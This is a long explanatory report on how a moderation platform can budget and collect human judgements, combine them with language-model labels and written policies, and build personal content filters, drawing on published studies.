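The platform can collect more judgements for some posts than for others. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing which examples to relabel worked better than relabelling them all in turn, but that choosing those with the most evenly split votes failed. That rule can select an example with 600 votes one way and 400 the other, although its correct label is practically certain if reviewers are right 60% of the time. It also passes over an example with three identical votes, even if all three are wrong.

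They instead calculated the probability that the current majority is wrong, assuming beforehand that every share of "remove" votes is equally likely. This probability is 31% after two votes for "remove" and one for "keep", 6% after three votes for "remove" and none for "keep", and almost zero after 600 against 400. They combined it with the classifier's uncertainty about the example. When reviewers were right 60% of the time, average accuracy over the 12 datasets was 79.5% with the combined rule and 73.7% with relabelling in turn.

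Rare violations give another reason to be selective, because mistakes about the many acceptable posts can swamp the correct labels for violations. Suppose 1,000 candidate posts include 250 violations, and reviewers are right 80% of the time on both kinds:

| Method | Judgements | Posts labelled as violations | Of these, real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement each | 1,000 | 350 | 200 (57%) |
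| Three judgements each | 3,000 | 302 | 224 (74%) |
| Two more only if the first is "remove" | 1,700 | 246 | 192 (78%) |

The third method costs slightly more than half as much as the second and gives cleaner violation labels, but it misses more violations because nobody rechecks posts that the first reviewer wanted to keep.

### When reviewers want different things

This arithmetic assumes that each post has a right answer and that reviewers make errors independently. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that real reviewers' errors are correlated and that some examples are harder than others. Either problem can remove the benefit of voting. Suppose reviewers are always right on 60% of posts and guess at random on the other 40%. Their average accuracy is 80%, as before, but a majority of five is also right only 80% of the time, because a majority of five random guesses is still right only half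 the time.

Agreement on real posts is similarly uneven. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, two reviewers agreed on 56–69% of comments about contested topics and on more than 90% of clear-cut ones. One judgement is probably enough for a clear-cut post such as a holiday photo, but even a fifth judgement of a borderline insult may show only that it is borderline.

The formula is unsuitable when reviewers disagree because they have different preferences. Suppose 60% of a community's members want a joke to stay up and 40% want it removed. One random member says "keep" 60% of the time, a majority of five does so 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time. A large panel will almost certainly return the majority's view, but the 40% are not making a mistake that more votes could correct. The majority label is also the same for this joke as for one that 95% of members would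 keep.

To measure the split itself, the platform has to record the share of "remove" votes and needs many more people per post. When opinion is evenly split, the typical error in the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five people, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100.

### How many raters a test needs

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the choice between items and raters for test data, where the aim is to find out which of two models is better. They used four collections of ratings:

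- the 107,620 comments from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey;
- DICES, with 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people;
- D3code, with 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries;
- 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five people answering three questions about each.

The researchers used a program that imitated the pattern of answers in each collection, which let them simulate any number of items and raters. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as people did, while model B's distribution contained 30% noise. The researchers then looked for the fewest ratings that could show a statistically significant difference between the models.

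The metrics used to score the models included accuracy, which compares the model's majority answer with people's, and total variation, which compares the full split of answers. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and 80% of the model's answers do, the two differ by 0.2 on "toxic" and 0.2 on "not toxic", for a total of 0.4.

| Data | Ratings needed for accuracy | Per item | Ratings needed for total variation | Per item |
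|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity survey | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

It was usually best to spread the ratings over as many items as possible when the target was the majority answer, but to concentrate them on fewer items when the target was the full split of ratings. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that results reflecting the range of opinion often need more than ten.

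The largest numbers of raters per item in the table are unsuitable for a moderation test, because 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, too few to represent threats, scams, nudity and religious abuse. The simulation treats items as draws from a single pattern, so it doesn't penalize a test for missing a whole kind of violation. The recommended number also depends on the statistical criterion. With the same 1,000 ratings of toxic comments, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest at five raters per comment, not 120. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to check the results by collecting new ratings.

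*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible at the same total cost.

Most simulations also draw each answer separately, whereas a real reviewer judges many posts and may be strict about all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account and found that the required budget grew. With one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data and from 40 to 100 for DICES.

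For the invented platform, it seems sensible to judge most training posts once and recheck the doubtful ones. To learn how divided its users are, the platform could also show each of 50 contested posts to 20 people. This would take 1,000 judgements, a fifth of the budget.

### Experts, crowd workers and language models

A language model can label far more posts than people can for the same money. Hakimi and colleagues tested whether such labels are good enough to train a classifier. They had crowd workers and GPT-5.2 label TikTok comments, trained small classifiers on each set of labels, and tested the classifiers against people's majority verdicts. The table shows results for two of the four classifiers, with F1 averaged over the two classes, hostile and other.

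| Training labels | Cost | F1, ModernGBERT | F1, german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 from people, chosen by active learning | $44 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers did better with all 24,774 model labels than with 3,800 human labels, and german-bert did worse. The $316 figure somewhat overstates the price of the human labels, because it includes a share of the repeated judgements that the researchers collected for the test set. At 5 cents per judgement, the 3,800 labels would have cost about $190, still nearly seven times the price of the model's labels.

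The wording of the question mattered for both people and the model. People agreed poorly when they had to answer a single question, so the researchers asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 flagged 30% of the comments when asked a single question about hostility. It flagged 22% when asked the two questions, about the same share as people did in the test set.

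Individual crowd workers are also a fairly low standard of comparison. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. An expert who checked 120 of Hakimi and colleagues' test comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. A crowd's majority verdict can therefore be a reasonable standard even when one worker's judgement is not.

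In Levi and colleagues' test on 1,500 videos about drugs, violence and children's content, professional reviewers had an F1 of 0.98. The best of six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, had 0.91. It cost $28 to $56 for the full set, compared with $974 for the professionals. The comparison favours the professionals because the answer key was their own labels, corrected by a senior colleague. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content.

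Model labels aren't always cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling one example costs up to $0.0025 with a model run on the researchers' own computers and about $0.36 with an expensive commercial model, compared with £0.41 for three crowd judgements. Collecting several labels for one post from the expensive model would cost more than the three crowd judgements.

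### Letting a model label the clear posts

A platform can use both people and a model through routing, where the model labels the posts it is confident about and sends the others to people. The invented platform might have a model label 20,000 candidate posts, accept the 18,000 most confident labels, and use 2,000 human judgements on the rest.

The platform needs some measure of confidence. It can use the model's predicted probability, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of consistency to decide which of a model's answers to trust and which to have checked, and improved results on mathematics and other reasoning problems. A third option is to ask several models and accept the label if they agree.

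Routing fails when the model is confidently wrong. If 2% of the 18,000 accepted labels were wrong, the training data would contain 360 errors that no reviewer had seen. Random errors would do limited damage, but if most of them were about one topic, the classifier would learn to repeat the mistake on that topic.

Hakimi and colleagues found both overconfidence and errors of this kind. When they trained classifiers on human labels, 2–14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.9. The share was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5. A platform that sent only less confident predictions to people would never check these errors. In every setup the researchers tried, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 also flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. This hardly affected the overall scores because few of the comments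 were about border control.

Adding more models doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. All six models in Levi and colleagues' test classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, so a rule that trusted unanimous models would have accepted the wrong label. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, while two people had a kappa of only 0.17. Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with a person. That task was about astronomy and the people found it very hard, but the result shows that models can agree closely without matching human judgement.

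Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding voters. By a standard formula, the average of n voters whose errors have a correlation of r is equivalent to the average of about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, nine models are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes.

A strict error limit can leave no items that the model may label on its own. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applied a routing rule to administrative texts, measuring errors by the money involved. The model could label 58% of the texts on its own at an error limit of 20%, but none at 10% or lower.

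The hypothetical platform should therefore also have people check some of the confident labels. Checking 300 would take two and a half hours, and if all were right, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. The sample should cover different topics and include plenty of "remove" labels. A random sample of confident "keep" labels might contain so few violations that a model that missed them all would still pass.

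A model can also speed up human review without deciding anything itself. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, showed Google's reviewers where in a video a violation was likely. Review times fell by 14% for violating videos longer than ten minutes and by 20% for those longer than 30 minutes. A later version suggested specific segments, and reviewers accepted 35% of them, so they were not approving everything. But Deodhar and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too much on the model and overlook violations it did not flag. To detect this, a platform could hide the suggestions for some posts and compare the results.

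### Full labels or quick preferences

People can also correct a model without working out the full answer themselves. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from moderation in which two models each estimate how risky a post is. A moderator can either investigate the post to determine its risk, or take a quick look and pick the better estimate.

Suppose one model puts the risk at 0.2 and the other at 0.6. If the moderator prefers the second, the true value is probably above 0.4, the midpoint. A full investigation might find that it is 0.7, which also shows which estimate was closer. A full label therefore includes the preference, and the budget has to satisfy

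ρ × (number of full labels) + (number of preferences) ≤ B,

where ρ is the price of a full label if a preference costs 1. If a preference takes 30 seconds and an investigation four minutes, ρ is 8. The invented platform could then buy 625 full labels, 5,000 preferences, or a mixture such as 300 full labels and 2,600 preferences.

Dong and colleagues' method first uses a small set of fully labelled posts to estimate how much a full label or a preference would reduce the uncertainty of the final result. It then gives every other post a probability of getting a full label, a preference or no judgement, depending on the post and on the two models' estimates. These probabilities minimize the expected uncertainty within the budget.

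It has been proved that some full labels are always necessary, because preferences alone can't reliably correct the models' errors. If the true risk is 0.9 and the models estimate 0.2 and 0.3, the moderator will prefer 0.3, which shows only that the risk is above 0.25. Preferences are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. When two models make the same mistake, as with the caffeine video, a preference between them provides very little information.

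The method estimates an overall quantity, such as the average risk of posts, and doesn't directly train a classifier to judge each post. Dong and colleagues tested it on the politeness of online requests and derived the preferences from existing human scores, so their experiment doesn't show how accurately or quickly people would state preferences themselves. Comparisons by real people are noisy. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), two judgements of the same pair of political statements agreed only 75% of the time. If each pair had a right answer and errors were independent, each judgement would be wrong about 14% of the time.

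### When to stop buying judgements

The platform doesn't have to spend its whole budget. After each batch of judgements, it can test the classifier on labelled posts kept out of training and plot the result against the number of judgements bought. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, increasing the number of human labels from 530 to 3,800 raised ModernGBERT's F1 by 0.023 for an extra $272, or about $118 per 0.01 of F1.

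The platform has to put a value on errors to decide whether an improvement is worth its price. If it values each avoided error at 5 cents and expects to use the classifier for 30 days, avoiding one error a day is worth $1.50. A batch of 500 judgements costs $65 at 13 cents each, so it has to prevent at least 44 errors a day to pay for itself.

| Judgements bought | Estimated errors per day | Reduction from last batch | Value of reduction |
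|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | – | – |
| 1,500 | 760 | 140 | $210 |
| 2,000 | 670 | 90 | $135 |
| 2,500 | 615 | 55 | $82.50 |
| 3,000 (forecast) | 580 | 35 | $52.50 |

The platform should stop at 2,500, because it expects the next batch to be worth less than its $65 cost. If missed violations are worse than wrongful removals, the platform can count them as larger losses. It can also increase the cost it assigns to a batch to account for the abuse reviewers would have to read.

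In practice, the curve is uneven. If the test posts include 100 violations and the classifier catches 70, its true recall could be from about 60% to 79%, so one weak batch may be due to chance. Using the same test posts every time makes the comparison steadier, and the platform can wait for two or three weak batches in a row before stopping.

A flat curve may also mean that the platform is buying the wrong kind of judgement. Sheng and colleagues suggest comparing how much the classifier improves with a new example and with another label on an old one. The platform could try this by buying 200 judgements of each kind, training a separate copy of the classifier on each set, and buying more of whichever kind helped more. It should stop buying judgements only when neither kind improves the classifier enough to justify the price.

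## Stating preferences in a written policy that a language model applies

So far, the invented platform's classifier has had to infer the rules from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier is never given the policy itself.

A large language model can read the policy each time it makes a decision, so a rule such as "Do not insult other users" covers thousands of insults that the platform has never labelled. The platform still needs human judgements, mainly to find where the written rule is unclear, to correct a model that misapplies it, and to test the result.

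### The instruction, the policy and the post

Liu and colleagues studied this approach at Meta. Their prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content to judge. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label. Language models produce text one small piece at a time and assign a probability to every possible next piece, so the platform can check how likely the model was to write "violation". If that probability is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.8, the platform removes the post.

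With models that reason first, this number is often close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already determined the answer. Meta's researchers therefore had the model reason about the same item several times and averaged the results. If four attempts give 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, the average is 0.74, which reflects the model's uncertainty better than any single attempt. On one task, averaging four attempts raised recall by 5 percentage points at a precision of 90%, and further attempts gave no further improvement.

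OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a free download in two sizes. It takes a policy and a text, reasons about them, and outputs a decision. CoPE-B-A4B, from the content classification company Zentropi, skips the reasoning and outputs only 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise, which makes it much faster. ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, considers CoPE-B-A4B suited to a different stage of moderation than slower reasoning models. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant, and runs its reasoning model only on that content.

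OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous posts to a person. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) work best. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly lowers accuracy, so a platform with many rules may get better results by checking each one separately.

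### How well models follow a policy

A model may ignore an unusual policy and apply its existing standard of what is offensive. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained Zentropi's first model on examples that paired the same post with a strict policy and the label "violation", and with a lenient policy and the label "acceptable". A model that ignored the policy would get one of the two wrong. For each subject, such as hate speech, the researchers wrote five policies ranging from very lenient to very strict. For some subjects, they also wrote versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a particular group was protected.

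In Zentropi's own tests, the newer model had an average F1 of 0.81 across seven subjects, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Zentropi's model scored between 0.72 (harassment) and 0.93 (self-harm). The test policies and posts were new, but they came from the same internal collection as the model's training data, which probably favours it.

When OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested models on several policies at once, it counted an item as correct only if the model was right about every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard had an accuracy of 46.3% on this measure, which can give much lower figures than scoring each policy separately. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 47% if its errors were independent.

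OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than its model. The gap can be large when a policy depends on insinuation and tone. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu had models sort posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. A model given the policy but no examples had an average precision and recall of about 50%. The same model reached about 77% after training on labelled posts.

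### Meta's training with a few hundred examples

A platform can combine the two approaches by giving a model the policy and training it on some expert judgements. Experts are slow, so the number of judgements matters. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of training on three policy-violation tasks from Meta's products, mostly using an open model with 7 billion parameters.

In supervised training, the model sees an item with the correct answer and learns to reproduce that answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Meta's method compares each answer's reward R with the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the rewards for the same item:

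A = (R − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose the model answers eight times for one example, and a single human label is used to grade all eight answers. If six are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the mean μ is 0.75 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to the right answers and weakens the reasoning that led to the wrong ones.

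With only a few hundred examples (661 on the first task and 200 on the third), reinforcement learning often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training on a few thousand examples typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points, but it helped little after supervised training on tens of thousands.

Reinforcement learning can work with so few examples because it mostly makes a model choose more consistently among answers it could already produce. On the second task, reinforcement learning after supervised training raised the share of right answers from 72% to 82%. A few hundred examples would probably help much less with a rule that the model can't apply at all.

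The method also needs careful tuning. On the first task, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 when the model learned from batches of 128 answers and 0.85 with batches of 2,048. A platform that picked the small batches might wrongly blame its labels or its policy.

### Why the reasoning got shorter

When Meta's researchers rewarded the model only for giving the correct label, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors in the reasoning also fell, but only because shorter reasoning contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

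The researchers responded by adding rewards for the required format, for a suitable length, and for reasoning that people or another language model judged to follow the policy. On the first task, the model Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.49 with rewards for accuracy and format. The length reward left it at 0.49, and the reward for good reasoning raised it to 0.61. The uncertainty intervals, 0.41–0.58 and 0.51–0.71, overlap, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

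Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its decision. Models that had supervised training first tended to write plausible justifications that fitted the label but had no basis in the policy. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. The reasoning can help a reviewer spot a misunderstanding, but it is weak evidence of why the model removed a post.

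### Sixty-one examples instead of 677

If all eight answers to an item are right, or all eight are wrong, every R equals μ and the accuracy reward teaches the model nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether they could train only on items where the model's answers were mixed:

1. They had Qwen3 8B answer each of 677 labelled examples six times, twice at each of three levels of randomness.
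2. They called an example easy if all six answers were right and hard if all six were wrong. The others were disagreement examples.
3. They trained the model separately on different combinations of these groups.

| Training examples | Number | F1 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.81 |
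| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |

The 61 disagreement examples worked as well as all 677, but the intervals overlap, so there is no reason to think they worked better. The clearest difference is that the 566 easy examples produced a noticeably worse model than the 61, even though there were nine times as many of them.

This is one result from one model and one task, and the paper has some inconsistencies. In the text, the 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples add up to 703, not 677. According to the text, removing hard examples consistently improves performance, but removing only those lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86. In the experiment with different rewards, the same model reached an F1 of at most 0.61 on the same task, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

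The selection also didn't save Meta any labels, because experts had already labelled all 677 examples. But a platform can detect disagreement without labels, so it could run the model six times on each unlabelled post and send only the posts with mixed answers to experts. At Meta's rate, experts would label about one post in eleven.

As with routing, experts would then never see the posts that the model consistently gets wrong. Meta's data contained more of these posts (76) than disagreement examples (61). In *BLM-Guard*, by contrast, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sought out such errors when they trained a model to check advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They ran the model four times on each example and collected those it got wrong every time.

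Both choices can make sense. A model's answer may consistently differ from the label because the model misapplies the rule or because the label is wrong. Training on the example is valuable in the first case and harmful in the second. People could reread 76 such posts in about 40 minutes and find out which explanation applies.

### What a written rule leaves out

The strongest case for written policies comes from people who build the tools that apply them. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) argues that when platforms change their standards, they can now revise a document instead of waiting months for new labels and retraining. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which sells a system that applies written policies. Willner describes making a filter for requests to undress real people in photographs. The first draft took 30 minutes and the difficult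 cases another 30. The filter performed well on the examples from X used to build it, but Willner hadn't tested it on other examples and expected somewhat lower accuracy on them.

Even by Willner's account, the method still takes human work. Finding realistic examples took Willner longer than writing the policy, and writing a clear policy is now the bottleneck. Willner also concedes that the method may not suit highly subjective categories.

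The invented platform's rule 4 shows why writing is hard. It reads "Do not insult other users", which seems clear enough. The platform asks five reviewers to apply it to three posts:

| Post | Votes to remove | What the rule doesn't settle | Platform's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lose a bet with your barber?", under a stranger's selfie | 3 of 5 | Whether mockery without a rude word is an insult | Remove |
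| "You idiot, you drove six hours to surprise me?", with three hearts | 2 of 5 | Whether affection is an exception | Keep |
| "He called me a worthless cow. How do I block him?" | 1 of 5 | What to do about quoted insults | Keep |

These 15 judgements take less than eight minutes. They show where the rule is unclear, but the votes don't decide what it should say. That is up to whoever is responsible for the policy, who might revise it like this:

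*Remove posts that belittle another user's intelligence, character or appearance, with or without rude words. Keep posts that quote an insult in order to report or criticize it, and posts in which the insult is clearly affectionate. If the affection is unclear, send the post to a reviewer.*

The new version settles all three posts but creates new problems. Under a strict reading, "I don't think you understood the article" belittles someone's intelligence, so the rule could now prohibit ordinary arguments. The next batch might also include "Our mayor is a clown", about a mayor who has an account. The platform then has to decide whether a politician counts as "another user", which nobody considered when writing the rule. It could add both posts to the policy as examples, marking the first "keep" and the second with its decision about the mayor.

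Some gaps in a policy concern a post's context rather than its words. The joke about the barber would be welcome in a forum where people post selfies to be mocked. Members of a group may also use a slur for themselves that would be abusive from an outsider. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) separates two questions about such reclaimed slurs: whether a policy allows for them at all, and whether the model follows the policy it has. Changing the policy's text can add a missing allowance but won't necessarily make the model follow it. The platform can add missing context, such as who wrote the post and where, to the prompt.

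Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because readers can't tell either from the post. "Clearly affectionate" is such a rule, and the platform could replace it with one based on visible text, such as "the post also thanks or praises the person". Reviewers and models would apply this more consistently, but it would protect sarcastic abuse like "Thanks for sharing, genius" and fail to protect a friendly "you idiot" with no thanks or praise.

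Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) worry in *Policy-as-Prompt* that such compromises will accumulate, and that platforms may come to prefer rules a model can apply over the rules they want. Asking people for their own opinions, without showing them the policy, offers some protection against this.

### The same rule in different words

A model can make different decisions when given two versions of a policy that mean the same thing to a person. Palla and colleagues tested this at Spotify on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled as acceptable or as one of several kinds of violation. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy written in several styles. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

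Two versions that scored almost the same, 78.90% and 78.97%, are more worrying for a platform because they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. At that accuracy, two versions could disagree on as many as 42% of items if they made their mistakes on different items. A comma would then decide whether some users' posts were removed, but a platform that compared only the overall scores would consider the versions interchangeable.

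The effect can be much larger. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured how often models wrongly flagged acceptable items. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of tests, the rate was 97% with the original instruction and 49% with a paraphrase. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reduced it to 33%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose only from 21% to 24% with the paraphrase. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier, but the difference between the two suggests that a platform should test the model it intends to use.

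Chakrabarti and colleagues turned this weakness into a way of finding unclear rules, which they call binocular labelling:

1. A person writes the policy.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
3. A model labels the same posts under both versions.
4. People look only at the posts with different labels and decide which label fits the original policy better.
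5. They revise the policy to settle those cases and start again, until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

Suppose the invented platform does this with 2,000 candidate posts, and the two versions of rule 4 give different results for 100 of them. Reviewers could judge those 100 in 50 minutes, instead of spending almost 17 hours on all 2,000. Many of the 100 would probably be borderline posts like those in the table, but nobody would have had to make them up.

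A model can make the same mistake under two versions of a policy, just as two models can agree on a wrong answer. If the model treats "cow" as an insult in every context, both versions will lead it to remove the complaint about being called a cow. People should therefore also check some posts that get the same decision under both versions.

Chakrabarti and colleagues used a policy for training only if people also agreed at about that level. A platform may never reach that level of agreement on rules where its reviewers want different things.

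### When the policy changes

Xiaohongshu's researchers measured how many old labels a policy change can make wrong. They added four exceptions to the policy on conflict between men and women. One exempted posts that express sadness without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship, and another exempted purely educational legal advice. The exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. The fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall from 76.6% to 65.6%.

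Lu and colleagues instead kept the labels outside the model, in a library of cases that moderators can edit. For each new post, a program finds the 16 most similar cases and takes a vote among the current labels of those that are similar enough. After the affected cases were relabelled, precision and recall were both about 83%, only 1 or 2 percentage points lower than before the change.

The library contained 40,000 cases, which would be far too expensive for the invented platform. In a separate test, F1 was 84% with 40,000 cases, 72% with 5,000 and 64% with 1,000. Someone also has to find the labels that a new rule makes outdated. Lu and colleagues recommend collecting examples of posts the rule affects, searching the library for similar cases and for keywords, and having moderators check the results.

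How much work it takes to update existing labels depends on whether the change narrows or widens the rule. When the invented platform exempts quoted insults, it has to recheck only the posts it had labelled as insults, which takes half an hour if there are 60. When it extends the rule to mockery without rude words, it has to search for outdated labels among the thousands of posts marked "keep".

*Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google responds quickly to new kinds of bad advertisement. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to a language model's prompt. The language model then makes the decision, whereas Xiaohongshu's system decides by a vote among similar cases. If a new scam appeared on the invented platform, reviewers could label a few examples and store them. When a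 similar post arrived, the program would add those examples to the prompt, and the model wouldn't need retraining. Google's researchers say they can enforce rules against new patterns in "O(1) days", which means a roughly constant time, presumably a few days. They also report that the system is better than traditional models at recognizing known violations and generalizing to new ones.

Editing a prompt is quicker still, but the platform then needs a new gold set (a small set of carefully labelled test posts), because the old one measures agreement with the old policy. If the new policy changes 20% of the labels, as at Xiaohongshu, a model that applies it perfectly will agree with only 80% of the old gold set, while a model that still applies the old policy could score 100%.

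Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the policy. In Zentropi's tests on sexual content, precision fell from 0.98 with its old model to 0.69 with its new one, even though the new model was slightly better on average across all subjects. The company advises customers who switch to revise their policies against a labelled gold set, and to recalibrate their thresholds because the new model tends to be more confident. Palla and colleagues suggest recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it, so that a platform that suddenly starts removing more posts can find out what changed.

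## Learning the preferences of one user or one community

The invented platform can justify collecting 5,000 judgements because the resulting classifier serves everyone who reads its posts. A personal filter serves one user, who also has to supply the judgements. At 30 seconds each, even 100 judgements would take 50 minutes.

Few people would spend long judging examples to train a personal content filter. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which people's main reasons for using social media were keeping in touch with friends and filling spare time. People use it in many short sessions, and they often keep the default settings even when they see the benefit of changing them. It is therefore realistic to ask each person for a few dozen judgements, with occasional corrections later.

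A few dozen random posts would contain very few that the user wants to hide. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) cites estimates that hate speech makes up less than 2% of posts on Twitter, and that about 6% of Reddit comments violate a broad set of norms. A user who saw 20 random posts would have a 67% chance of seeing no examples if 2% of posts were ones to hide, and a 29% chance if 6% were. A personal filter therefore needs other information, such as the user's own description of what to hide or other people's ratings.

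### Three ways to build a filter in 15 minutes

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal test set. On average, they wanted to remove 35. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order:

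- With the labelling tool, they marked more comments as "keep" or "remove", and a simple classifier learned from their answers. The tool used uncertainty sampling to choose the comments.
- With the rule tool, they listed phrases to block, combined lists, and added exceptions. A language model suggested similar phrases, and the tool also caught spelling variants.
- With the prompt tool, they described unwanted comments in their own words and could add examples. GPT-4 then applied the description, much as a policy-reading classifier applies a platform's policy.

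The table shows the average differences between the finished filters. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Prompts minus labelling | Prompts minus rules | Rules minus labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.141* | 0.105* | 0.036 |
| Recall | 0.205* | 0.232* | −0.027 |
| Precision | 0.074 | −0.023 | 0.097* |
| Accuracy | −0.003 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

Prompts had the best F1 because they caught more of the unwanted comments. With about 35 unwanted comments per person, they caught roughly seven more than labelling did. Accuracy was the same, so prompts must also have removed roughly seven more acceptable comments. This makes prompts much more useful to a user who mainly wants to avoid unwanted comments, but no better for one who considers both errors equally bad. The participants included both kinds. One wanted to keep seeing frustrating opinions to avoid an echo chamber,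 while another didn't mind losing some harmless comments because there would always be more to read.

The trade-off would be worse in an ordinary comment section. The researchers chose the comments so that nearly half were toxic according to Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. If only 5 in every 100 comments were unwanted and the error rates stayed the same, prompts would catch one more unwanted comment per 100 than labelling but wrongly remove about ten more acceptable ones. The real number of wrongful removals would probably be lower, because a sample this toxic also contains many borderline comments that are easy to misjudge.

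### Why the filters stopped improving

Prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and then improved very little. The rule filters kept catching more unwanted comments for the full 15 minutes, which narrowed the F1 gap between the two from 0.155 to 0.105.

Precision hardly improved with either prompts or rules. Participants found it harder to narrow their existing categories of unwanted comments, and tended to add new ones instead. One participant couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" and "kill". Another found that the filter had removed "Jessica is the best" and could only guess why. Some pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still didn't remove it.

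The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, which was recent at the time. Newer models follow detailed instructions better, so they would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a better model wouldn't help users who can't say exactly what they want to hide.

### Which preferences suit which tool

Participants had no clear overall favourite when asked which tool they would use in real life. The best choice depended on how well they could describe their own preferences.

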